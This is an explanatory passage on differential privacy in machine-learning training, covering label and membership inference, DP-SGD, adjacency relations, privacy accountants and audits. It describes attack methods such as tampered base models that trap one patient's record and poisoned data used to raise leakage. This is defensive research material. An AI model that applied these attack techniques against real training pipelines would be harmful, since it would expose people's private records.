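Many of the correct guesses in these experiments may come from generalisation rather than from leaks about individual records. Fu and colleagues also used their attack with known labels on records that had never been in the training data, so their results can be used to check this.

| Data | Records used in training | Records never used |
|---|---|---|
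| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80% | 63% |
| Questions from Yahoo Answers | 63% | 64% |
| Criteo advertising clicks | 68% | 68% |
| Breast tissue images (F1 score) | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Being in the training data made almost no difference in three of the four cases, with a substantial gap only for the photographs. In the other three, the attacker gained a useful predictor, which may be a serious loss for the label holder's business, but learned hardly anything that depended on a particular person's label.

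Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested the objection by changing the labels so they no longer matched the natural groups in the data. For handwritten digits, the label became whether the digit was odd or even. They report that the accuracy of an attack that uses some known labels fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, and conclude that its earlier success was largely an illusion.

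Most of that fall comes from the scale they used. To compare a two-label task with a ten-label task, they divided the accuracy by 50%, the rate for guessing odd or even, and multiplied by 10%, the rate for guessing a digit. A perfect attack would score 20% on this scale, so 18.7% means the attacker still got about 93% of the labels right. The evidence against attacks that only cluster the data is stronger. On photographs of house numbers, the clustering attack's score fell from 20.5% to 9.6%, and guessing would score 10%.

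As a defence, the same work suggests moving the cut layer earlier so that the label party runs more of the network. Moving it three layers lowered the clustering attack's accuracy on house numbers from 73% to 21%, and lowered the accuracy of the attack with known labels from 84% to 65%. The joint model remained just as accurate. But this defence does not address attacks that use the sign of the gradient, which Liu and colleagues found almost unaffected by the change of labels.

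A mislabelled record is the clearest test of whether an attack recovers the label the data holder recorded. Suppose a clinic has recorded bipolar disorder for a patient whose note looks like depression, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 5%. An attacker who clusters similar notes will wrongly infer that the recorded label is depression. In split training with bipolar disorder as label 1, the returned gradient is −0.95w, and its sign reveals the recorded label despite that low probability. An attack on the finished model is also most likely to succeed on such a record, because fitting an unlikely label requires a large change to the model. For the same reason, Pradhan and colleagues include deliberately mislabelled canaries in their tests of privacy guarantees.

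A correct but unexpected diagnosis has the same effect on training as a mistaken label, as does a low rating from someone who usually likes such films.

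## What differential privacy guarantees, and for which change to the data

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any single record can affect a trained model, even if the record has an unexpected label or an attacker has turned it into an outlier. This limit is a mathematical property of the training procedure, so the hospital doesn't have to foresee the attack. But it applies to one specified change to the data, such as removing a patient's note. If the attacker is trying to detect a different change, the published privacy parameter overstates the protection.

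### A limit on every attacker

Suppose the hospital could train on either of two datasets, D and D′, where D contains a certain woman's note and D′ is the same without it. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can lead to many different models. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set S of possible models,

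Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

ε limits how much more likely her note can make any outcome. If ε and δ were both zero, the two datasets would produce every model equally often, and the model would contain no information about any note. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. TensorFlow's tutorial on private training recommends setting δ below one divided by the number of training records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen note in full could meet the definition with δ at about that value.

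The definition becomes a limit on membership inference if S contains all the models for which the attacker would say "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that swapping the two datasets gives a second limit: 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to such limits on the false positive and false negative rates. The limits apply to every possible test, so they hold even for an attacker who has the final weights and a million shadow models.

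The table gives the largest share of members an attacker could find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column assumes a common case, in which every training step uses the whole dataset and adds Gaussian noise.

| ε | Limit from the definition alone | Limit with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% |

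At ε = 8, the definition alone barely limits how well an attack can identify members. The Gaussian limit is much lower because a single pair of ε and δ doesn't fully describe the noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proposes describing a procedure by its whole trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members at each false-positive rate. A function in Google's *Source code for dp_accounting.pld.pld_privacy_accountant* (2021) calculates this kind of limit, returning an upper bound on the true-positive rate for any false-positive rate the user enters.

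### One training step with clipping and noise

The usual way to fine-tune a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each step works as follows.

1. The software picks a batch by including each record independently with probability q, a method called Poisson sampling.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, it shrinks the gradient to length C without changing its direction. This is clipping.
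3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

With C = 1, for example, clipping scales the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in any direction. One note can move the sum by at most 1, which the noise hides well. But 200 notes whose gradients point the same way can move it by up to 200, so the model can still learn what they have in common.

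Label flipping, data traps and some altered base models all work by giving a record an unusually large gradient. DP-SGD limits this effect by clipping each record's gradient to a norm of at most C. Poisoning can still raise an ordinary record's gradient norm from nearly zero to C, so it can increase leakage under DP-SGD, but only up to the limit that differential privacy guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argue that worst-case guarantees matter even to patients whose records are typical.

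Sampling provides further protection because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the target. If batches from the hospital's 20,000 notes average 200 notes, q is 1%, and a given note appears in about five batches over 500 steps. DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting* (2026) reports ε = 3.77 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for an example with 512 steps, σ = 3 and q = 10%. If every step used every record, ε would exceed 60 with the same noise, although each step would also carry about ten times as much signal.

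Every step reveals a little more, so the hospital needs a program called an accountant to work out the total. Google's *Privacy Accountant* (2026) describes two methods. One tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under the two datasets. This method is nearly exact but can be slow. The other, based on Rényi differential privacy, summarises that distribution with a set of averages. It is faster but usually gives a somewhat higher ε than necessary.

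The accountant's ε holds only for the sampling method that the user enters. Many training programs shuffle the records and work through them in fixed batches, but report the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) shows that the true ε for shuffled batches can be much higher. TensorFlow's documentation now marks the function *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy* as deprecated, partly because it assumes Poisson sampling, "which is rarely used in practice".

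### Why poisons cannot raise the limit

Tramèr and colleagues state that training with differential privacy protects a person's data in any dataset, even a poisoned one. That conclusion follows from five premises.

1. The inequality holds for every pair of adjacent datasets, including pairs that an attacker has designed.
2. The poisons are in both datasets. The attacker compares the honest records, the poisons and the target with the same honest records and poisons without the target.
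3. Training starts from the same base weights in both cases.
4. The target is one protected unit, such as one record.
5. The change the attacker wants to detect is a change that the guarantee covers.

If all five premises hold, even the worst possible poisons leave the limit on the attacker unchanged, because the proof already covers the worst possible dataset. The first premise is part of the definition. The other four depend on what the hospital does.

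An attacker who adds 20 copies of a woman's note does not weaken her guarantee, because the copies are in both of the datasets being compared, the one with her own note and the one without it. The guarantee can weaken if the hospital first cleans its data with a rule that makes the treatment of one record depend on others. Suppose its software deletes every note that appears more than 20 times. If her note is in the data, there are 21 copies and the software deletes them all, but if it isn't, the attacker's 20 copies stay. The two datasets that reach DP-SGD then differ by 20 records instead of one. A cleaning rule that judges each record by itself, such as a limit on length, avoids this problem.

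The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the base weights. DP-SGD clips each gradient whatever the current weights are, so a privacy backdoor in the weights can raise leakage up to the limit but not past it. However, the proof requires that the base weights not depend on whether the target is in the private data. This condition fails if the hospital uses last year's model, trained on many of the same patients, as this year's base. The privacy losses from the two rounds then combine. If each round alone has Gaussian noise that gives ε = 4.4, the two together give about 6.6.

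A guarantee for fine-tuning also does not cover what the base model learned earlier. ClinicalBERT, the model in one of the backdoor experiments, had already been trained on hospital notes. If a patient's notes were in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the guarantee would limit how much fine-tuning adds to what the model reveals about her, but not what the downloaded model already reveals.

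### A patient with ten notes

Most DP-SGD guarantees are record-level, meaning that they protect one training example. A patient with a chronic illness may have ten notes in the data, and to remove her the hospital has to remove all ten. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records the general rule gives a privacy parameter of kε and multiplies δ by

1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε).

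With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten notes, this gives ε = 10 and δ = 0.13. A privacy accountant designed for groups of records can give a tighter bound, but the hospital cannot truthfully tell this patient that her ε is 1. The same problem arises if a nurse has pasted one diagnosis into three notes, because the record-level guarantee limits what each note reveals, not what the three reveal together.

User-level differential privacy treats all of one person's data as a single unit. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) write in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* that real systems usually need this kind. A hospital can provide it by clipping each patient's combined gradient, instead of each note's, to length C. Or it can limit the number of notes per patient and calculate the guarantee for a group of that size. TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement*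 prints a user-level guarantee if the developer enters such a limit.

The unit can also be larger than a person. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* (2026) calculates the guarantee for one client, meaning one participant in federated learning. A client is usually one person when the participants are phones, but it can also be a whole hospital. The guarantee then hides the hospital's entire contribution, so it covers all its patients except those who are also in another hospital's data.

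Even a user-level guarantee covers only the records assigned to a person, not facts about that person in other records. If a woman's sister has a note mentioning that the woman has Huntington's disease, removing all of the woman's own notes leaves that sentence in the data. The woman's guarantee covers it only if the hospital counts her sister's note as partly hers, which requires someone to recognise the connection.

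### Tuning, tampered code and large ε

Before releasing a model, developers usually train several versions with different learning rates or clipping limits. Choosing among them can reveal private data, even though each version satisfies differential privacy on its own. Suppose the hospital trains 20 models, each with ε = 4.4 from Gaussian noise, and releases the one that performs best on public notes. Treating all 20 as published gives a valid but weak guarantee, with a total ε of about 28.

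A better analysis takes into account that the hospital publishes only the best result. Google's *DpEvent* describes this case as running a procedure a random number of times and returning the best output. If the hospital draws the number of attempts from a geometric distribution with a mean of 20, the formula in Google's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* gives a total ε of roughly 9. That is about twice the ε of a single run, so a hospital that tunes on its private notes and reports ε = 4.4 understates the risk.

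Tampered code is more serious because the proof applies to a particular algorithm, and the hospital may be running a different one. Tramèr and colleagues class an attacker who controls the training code as stronger than a poisoner. The guarantee still holds under a malicious loss function if untampered software computes each record's gradient separately, clips it to a length of at most C and adds the noise. It fails if the attacker's code can change the weights directly, skip the noise or mix records together before clipping. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, mixes records even without an attacker. It rescales each record using averages over the whole batch, so one patient's data affects everyone else's gradient.

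Even when all the premises hold, the resulting limit can be too weak to be useful. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls differential privacy a rigorous defence "if meaningfully applied", and a hospital that publishes ε = 20 does not really meet that condition.

Even weak guarantees often stop known attacks. *DIME* (2026) tested five membership attacks on image generators trained with DP-SGD on 1,000 photographs of faces. At ε = 1, 4 and 10, all five did little better than guessing, and the paper concludes that DP-SGD is a complete defence. That conclusion is too strong for ε = 10, because the paper tested only five attacks on one dataset and measured average accuracy, which can hide a few badly exposed people. The researchers also kept all photographs of the same person on one side of the split between members and non-members. This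 made the comparison fair but left out people with photographs on both sides, a case that a record-level guarantee does not address.

### Removing a note or replacing it

So far, the protected change has been removing a record. The adjacency relation is the rule for which datasets count as one change apart, and three such relations are common.

Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has a single record more than the other. This matches membership inference.

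Under zero-out adjacency, the hospital replaces the record with a blank one that contributes a gradient of zero, which *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* calls a "ghost" record. The attacker still tries to infer membership, but the two datasets have the same size. That helps when the training software needs a fixed number of fixed-size batches, because such software could not run on a dataset with one record fewer. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) stresses that zero-out is a device for analysing the algorithm and doesn't change the training.

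Under substitute adjacency, one record replaces another. The woman is in both datasets, but her note lists depression in one and bipolar disorder in the other. This matches attribute inference, including label inference, but is broader than either attack because every field of the record can change. If only the label can change, the guarantee is label DP, which has its own methods.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists "unbounded DP" as another name for the add/remove relation and "bounded DP" as another name for substitution. The names differ because only substitution keeps the size of the dataset fixed.

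In DP-SGD, a label is harder to hide than membership because changing it can move the sum of clipped gradients twice as far. If the hospital removes a note, the sum loses one vector of length at most C. If it replaces the note with a relabeled copy, the sum loses one such vector and gains another, so it can move by as much as 2C when the two point in opposite directions.

Changing a label produces this situation in the simplest classifiers. In a final layer that chooses between two labels, a record's gradient for the weights has the same form as in split learning, (p − y)a, with the layer's input a in place of w. If p is 0.3 and a has length 10, the gradient has length 7 for label 1 and length 3, in the opposite direction, for label 0. With C = 1, clipping shortens both to length 1. Removing the record therefore moves the sum by 1, and changing its label moves the sum by 2. If a is short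 enough that the gradients are not clipped, changing the label moves the sum by less than 2C, so the factor of two is a worst case.

To work out how far a guarantee for removal protects against replacement, treat the replacement as one removal followed by one addition. Let D⁻ be the dataset without the woman's note and D′ the dataset with the replacement. Applying the definition twice gives

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D⁻) in S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D′) in S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

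With AR for add/remove and S for substitute, the conversion is therefore

ε_S = 2ε_AR and δ_S = (1 + e^(ε_AR)) × δ_AR.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, an attacker starts out 10% sure that the woman's label is bipolar disorder. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^(ε_S). Here ε_S = 2, so the attacker's belief can rise to 45%. A hospital that mistakenly applied its add/remove figure of ε = 1 to labels would expect a rise to 23% at most.

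The reverse conversion does not work in general. A program that prints the exact number of records in a dataset is perfectly private under substitution, because replacing a record leaves the number unchanged. It provides no privacy under add/remove, because anyone who knows how many other records there are can tell whether a particular record is included.

### The same 500 steps under both definitions

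The difference is easiest to calculate when every step uses the whole dataset, because there is no sampling. Pillutla and colleagues explain μ-Gaussian differential privacy, a convenient measure for this case. A procedure has this property if telling from its output which of the two datasets it used is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. A smaller μ means more privacy.

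In one step, removing a record moves the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ. Over T steps, μ grows with the square root of T, to √T/σ. With 500 steps and a noise multiplier of √500, or about 22.4, μ is 1. Substituting a record can move the sum by up to 2C at every step, so the same run has μ = 2 under substitution.

The formula that Pradhan and colleagues use converts μ into the usual parameters:

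δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below x. Setting δ to 10⁻⁵ and solving for ε gives the values in the table.

| | Add/remove or zero-out | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's question | Was her note used? | Which version of her note was used? |
| Largest change to the sum in one step | C | 2C |
| μ after 500 steps | 1 | 2 |
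| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | about 4.4 | about 10 |
| Most true positives at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 1.8% | 13.8% |
| Best accuracy when both answers are equally likely | 69% | 84% |

The model and the noise are the same in both columns. The next section describes experiments that test whether training on real data comes close to the values in the second column.

Here ε more than doubles, from 4.4 to 10. The conversion rule only doubles it, to ε_S = 8.8, but also raises δ to about 0.0008, some eighty times the original. To keep δ at 10⁻⁵, the hospital would have to start from an add/remove guarantee with a much smaller δ, and the rule would then give an ε_S of about 11. The direct calculation gives 10 because it uses the actual shape of the noise, whereas the rule has to work for any algorithm. Pradhan and colleagues recommend the direct calculation for the same reason.

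Noise multipliers are also hard to compare across papers. Google's documentation defines the multiplier as the standard deviation of the noise divided by C. Pillutla and colleagues divide by the largest possible change to the sum, which is 2C under substitution, their default relation. The same multiplier then means twice as much noise under their convention.

### What common software assumes

A developer who doesn't choose an adjacency relation will usually get an add-or-remove-one guarantee. Google's documentation gives this as the default for both of its accountants, and DeepMind's example with ε = 3.77 uses that default. TensorFlow's privacy statement also assumes add-or-remove-one. In Opacus, a popular PyTorch library for private training, *RDPAccountant* takes the noise multiplier and sampling rate at each step and has no adjacency setting. Pradhan and colleagues list Opacus among the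 libraries that assume add-or-remove-one.

Research papers are less consistent about which change to the data they consider. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* notes that work on sampling has mostly used add/remove, while the original analysis of DP-SGD with trade-off curves used substitution. Two papers that both report ε = 4 may therefore be reporting guarantees of different strength.

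In some libraries, the sampling method limits the choice of adjacency. Flower's accounting code accepts Poisson sampling only with add/remove, and fixed-size random batches only with replace-one, its name for substitution. Google's Rényi accountant has the same restriction on replace-one, so neither tool can calculate a substitution guarantee for ordinary Poisson-sampled DP-SGD. However, *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches* (2024) derives bounds for substitution with Poisson sampling, as well as bounds for fixed-size batches.

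For training without sampling, Google's Rényi accountant applies the same formula whichever relation the developer selects. A developer who selects replace-one and enters the noise divided by C, which is how the documentation defines the multiplier, gets the add/remove answer and has to halve the multiplier to get the right one. Google's other accountant, which tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, passes the selected relation to its calculation for Gaussian noise, with or without Poisson sampling. Pradhan and colleagues have also published an adapted version of a Microsoft accountant that computes substitution guarantees for Poisson-sampled training. With either of these last two tools, a hospital that wants to protect diagnoses can calculate the relevant ε before training and add noise if it is too high.

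## Testing the guarantee by replacing one record

In the last example, the same 500 training steps gave ε = 4.4 for removing a note and ε = 10 for replacing it. These limits hold against every possible attacker, so an attack on a real model might achieve much less. To test this, a privacy auditor attacks the training procedure many times and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. Audits usually compare training with and without a record. Pradhan and colleagues instead compared training on a record with training on its replacement, as in label inference.

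### How an audit turns guesses into a value of ε

1. The auditor chooses a target record z and a replacement z′, such as the same note with a different diagnosis.
2. The auditor trains many models with DP-SGD. Before each run, a coin toss decides whether the training data contains z or z′. The other records stay the same.
3. The auditor gives each finished model a score that should be higher if it saw z. One choice is the model's raw output (logit) for z minus its logit for z′.
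4. The auditor guesses "z" for every model whose score is above a threshold and counts the mistakes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of z′ models mistaken for z models, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of z models mistaken for z′ models.
5. Both rates might be low by luck, so the auditor replaces each with an upper confidence bound. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution.
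6. The auditor converts the two bounds into a lower bound on μ, the Gaussian measure of privacy loss:

μ_lower = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The formula that links μ, ε and δ then gives a lower bound on ε.

Suppose an auditor trains 2,500 models, half on each version of a note, and makes 200 mistakes in each half. Both error rates are 16%, which would give μ = 1.99 and an ε of about 9.9. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as high as 18.2%, so the auditor can claim only μ = 1.82 and ε = 8.9. That ε is still twice the add/remove figure of 4.4 and below the substitute figure of 10.

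Much of this estimate comes from the Gaussian step. The formula ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR), which is valid for any algorithm, gives only 1.5 for the same errors. Even an attack that made no errors on these 2,500 models could prove a lower bound of no more than about 5.8 with this formula. The Gaussian formula gives a higher value because it assumes that the errors follow the Gaussian trade-off curve at every threshold. This assumption is exactly true in the worst case if every training step uses the whole dataset. With random batches it is an approximation, although a good one for DP-SGD according to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026).

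The auditor must also choose the threshold without looking at the scores used in the calculation. Dorseuil and colleagues found that many published audits tried several thresholds on the same scores and reported the highest ε, which tends to be too high because the results are noisy. Without a correction, the reported values exceeded the proven limits up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods lowered the reported values by 5% to 93%. One valid method is to pick the threshold using some of the models and count the mistakes on the rest. Another is to list the thresholds in advance and use a higher confidence level for each. Pradhan and colleagues used a fixed threshold, which is valid if they set it before seeing the scores.

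An audit can refute a claimed ε. If the lower bound is above the claim, then, at the stated confidence level, either the software contains an error or the claim concerns a different change to the data. Dorseuil and colleagues give wrongly calibrated noise and faulty sampling as examples of such errors. But an audit cannot prove that a model is private. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that finding the true ε would require the best possible combination of dataset, canary and test. In practice nobody can search every combination, so a measured ε of 0.5 may mean that training leaks very little or that the attack was poor.

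### Five ways to choose the replacement

An audit reveals little if the replacement affects training in almost the same way as the target. The best replacement has a gradient of the same length as the target's but in the opposite direction, because this moves the sum of clipped gradients by the full 2C. Pradhan and colleagues tried five ways to approximate such a replacement.

| Replacement | How the auditor makes it | What the attacker needs |
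|---|---|---|
| Opposed gradients, invented dataset | The two versions have gradients of length C in opposite directions, and all other records have zero gradients | Control of the whole dataset |
| Opposed gradients, real dataset | The two versions push a single weight by C in opposite directions | The ability to insert gradients; the clipping limit and training settings |
| Crafted input | The label stays the same, and the auditor optimises the features | The target record, similar data and the training settings |
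| Wrong label | The features stay the same, and the auditor picks the label with the most opposed gradient | The same as for a crafted input |
| Natural record | The auditor picks a real record with the most opposed gradient from data not used in training | The same as for a crafted input |

With the invented dataset, the two versions differ by the full 2C at every step that uses the record, and no other record affects the result. This is the worst case the substitute limit allows for.

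In the version with a real dataset, the auditor first trains a model without noise and finds the weight that changes least. Other records barely affect that weight, so its final value is good evidence of which gradient the auditor inserted. Unlike an ordinary user, a participant in federated learning can insert gradients.

In the last three methods, the auditor's only intervention is to replace one record before training starts. The auditor chooses as the target a record that a reference model, trained without differential privacy, predicts with little confidence. To craft an input, the auditor starts from a blank one and changes it step by step until its gradient points away from the target's and has a similar size. The wrong-label method is closest to the insurer's question about a patient, because only the diagnosis differs between the two datasets.

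### Leakage above the add/remove figure

Pradhan and colleagues used 25,000 runs for each estimate with the invented dataset. The measured ε was above the add/remove limit and almost equal to the substitute limit. It was also below the value from the general conversion rule, which supports their advice to calculate the substitute limit directly.

They then audited training on real data, with 2,500 models per audit, and repeated each audit three times. Two of the models were fine-tuned, one using ViT-B-16, an image transformer, and the other using Sentence-BERT, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers.

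| | Images | Film reviews | Shopping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500 CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 sentences from SST-2 | 50,000 records from Purchase100 |
| What they trained | Last layer of ViT-B-16 | A linear layer on Sentence-BERT | A three-layer network, from scratch |
| Trainable weights | 768 | 384 | 89,828 |
| Training steps | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Chance that a step uses a given record | 100%, 25% or 6.25% | 100% or 25% | 25% or 6.25% |
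| Leakage with inserted gradients | Above the add/remove limit | Close to the substitute limit | Close to the substitute limit |
| Leakage after replacing one input record | Above the add/remove limit at high sampling rates | Above the add/remove limit in some audits | Not above the add/remove limit |

In both fine-tuning experiments, replacing one ordinary input before training was therefore enough to exceed the limit that most software reports, even though the attacker saw only the finished model. No measurement exceeded the substitute limit. In the image experiment, inserting a gradient or a crafted input barely changed accuracy on new pictures, so an organisation would not notice such a replacement from the model's performance.

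The network trained from scratch leaked less when the attacker could replace only an input. Pradhan and colleagues point to its random starting weights and its different optimiser, DP-Adam. It also had over a hundred times as many trainable weights as either fine-tuned layer, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Inserting gradients still brought its leakage close to the substitute limit. The add/remove figure covered the input attacks they tried on this network, but it is not guaranteed to cover others.

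### Why this does not break differential privacy

These audits tested how well one could tell which of two notes was in the data. The substitute limit applies to that test, rather than the add/remove figure, and the measured leakage stayed within it.

In the example with 2,500 models, the auditor compared two versions of the note and measured an ε of at least 8.9, although the software had reported 4.4. The software's figure is correct for membership, but the hospital would be wrong to tell patients that 4.4 limits what an attacker can learn about their diagnoses. There would be an error in the code or the proof if the auditor had found 8.9 when comparing training with and without the note, or 12 when comparing the two versions.

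### How far the result reaches

The fine-tuned layers were tiny. The rank-8 adapters for a single large weight matrix can have 85 times as many trainable parameters as the image model's final layer. Pradhan and colleagues did not audit low-rank adapters or any model that generates text, so the case for applying their result to a large language model depends on the theory, which holds for a model of any size, rather than on measurement.

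The attacker also knew the learning rate, the number of steps and the sampling rate. An organisation can keep these secret, which would make the attack harder. The target was a record that the reference model predicted poorly, so the results describe a badly exposed patient rather than a typical one.

Input replacements worked less well at low sampling rates and late in training. The 1% sampling rate in the earlier hospital example is well below the lowest rate in these experiments. Longer training also weakened the attack, because keeping the same total ε over more steps requires more noise at each step. An inserted gradient keeps its full length throughout training, whereas a real record's gradient changes as the model learns.

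The clipping limit C matters for a similar reason. Raising C adds noise but does not lengthen gradients that are already shorter than C, so it better hides the records that produce them. When Pradhan and colleagues raised C, crafted inputs and natural records lost much of their effect. The wrong-label replacement was less sensitive to the change, so a hospital should not rely on a high C to hide diagnoses.

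The weak results at low sampling rates are partly due to a shortage of data. The measured ε was still rising when the number of models reached 2,500, so a longer audit would have found more leakage. But auditors would have to run far more training than most organisations can afford. Running one audit three times required training 7,500 models, which is practical for a layer of 768 weights but not for a large language model.

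### A tampered base model that nearly reaches the limit

An attacker who supplies the base model can make an ordinary record behave almost like the ideal canary. Feng and Tramèr showed this for membership with a variant of their data trap. The attacker sets the frozen part of the model so that one unit gives a large output for the target record and zero for every other record. In the simplest version, the victim trains only the final layer, and the target is the only record that affects the weights connecting this unit to the model's outputs.

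Even after clipping, almost all of the target's gradient falls on those few weights, and it pushes them the same way each time the target appears in a batch. This is the worst case that the proof for DP-SGD has to cover. After fine-tuning, the attacker submits the target and compares the outputs with those of the original model. Because the unit's output is large and the attacker knows its value, the attacker can work out from the change in the outputs how far the weights have moved.

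Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned a small image network on CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 1 and a 1% chance of using each record in a step. They calculated the attacker's success directly from the two probability distributions instead of training thousands of models.

| ε proved for DP-SGD | Passes through the data | Lower bound from the attack | Share of the proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 64% |
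| 3 | 27 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 5 | 69 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 8 | 156 | 5.8 | 72% |

These bounds assume that the whole gradient falls on the chosen weights. In the experiments at least 97% of it did, and the remainder lowers the results slightly. Training a three-layer network instead of only the final layer gave a similar share, 72%, at ε = 3.

Some gap remains because the proof allows for an attacker who sees the model after every step. At ε = 8, training takes 15,600 steps and uses the target in about 156 of them. With C = 1, the target pushes the weights by a total of 156, while the noise from all 15,600 steps has a standard deviation of about 125. An attacker who sees only the final model has to deal with all of that noise, while one who could watch each step would know which part to ignore.

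The same figures show that an attack can come close to the limit and still identify few people. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this attacker would detect the target in only about 3% of cases. But the experiment also shows that real attacks do not always fall far short of the proven limit. Developers often accept an ε of 8 or more because they hope attacks will fall short, and Feng and Tramèr conclude that such a loose guarantee is unsafe if the supplier of the base model cannot be trusted.

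The attack has practical weaknesses. The trap has to survive the noise added during training, which is easiest if the attacker also chooses the final layer's starting weights. The fine-tuned networks classified only 36% to 52% of new pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so a victim might look for a better model. Feng and Tramèr tested only membership, but their formulas imply that the trap would distinguish two candidate labels about as well as it detects membership, since the label determines which output weight the target increases.

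### Auditing a language model in one run

In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed a way to audit a model using many canaries in one training run, instead of retraining the model thousands of times to test one canary. A separate coin toss decides whether each canary goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for those with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

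Differential privacy limits how many of these guesses can be right, even though all the scores come from the same model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no attacker can expect to be right more than 73% of the time. If the auditor does much better than that, ε must be higher than 1. The method saves much computation but can't confirm a large ε without many canaries. With δ = 0, an auditor who made 1,000 guesses and got every one right could claim only that ε is at least 5.8, at 95% confidence. Dorseuil and colleagues found that researchers often chose the number of guesses after seeing which number gave the highest ε, the same selection problem they found in other audits.

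One-run audits often measure far less leakage than the proof allows. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used a computer search to design image canaries that reveal as much as possible. For an image network trained from scratch at ε = 8, the measured ε averaged 0.39 over five runs. Feng and Tramèr's results are a reason to suspect that the audit missed leakage, rather than that the network leaks twenty times less than the proof allows.

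Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no guess discards how strong the evidence was. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the strength of the signal that each canary leaves in the training updates. They show that the sum of these signals approaches a normal distribution, and they use this to raise the lower bounds obtained from a single run. Their auditor has to see the updates during training, which the hospital could do but an outsider with only the finished tool could not.

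### Canaries that a language model will memorise

For text, auditors first have to work out what makes a canary effective. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes an audit of Gemma 2, a Google language model, fine-tuned with differential privacy on a collection of conversations. The canaries were tokens from the model's vocabulary that never occur in those conversations. According to *ContextLeak* (2025), Ashwinee Panda and others tested several kinds of canary and found that tokens absent from the rest of the training data work best.

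Such canaries don't look like anything a person would write. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, have a language model write canaries instead. They ask it for a realistic office email and raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The result is odd enough to stand out but close enough to normal text for the audited model to learn it. The auditor needs no private data to make these canaries, so anyone can inspect them.

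They tested the method on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which they fine-tuned on the Enron emails using low-rank adapters. They wrote 6,000 canaries of each kind, put half into the training data and held back the rest. For each canary, they measured how much fine-tuning raised its probability. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to recognise as members. Canaries with more moderate temperatures worked best when the attacker had to complete the text, because a model rarely produces very strange endings.

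The best canary also depends on how much of the model the developer trains. In tests on a smaller Gemma model, rank-4 adapters memorised fairly ordinary text most easily, while rank-64 adapters could memorise stranger text. Strings of random tokens were poor canaries for the adapters but very effective when every weight was trained. A canary that works for full fine-tuning may therefore make a model with small adapters look safer than it is.

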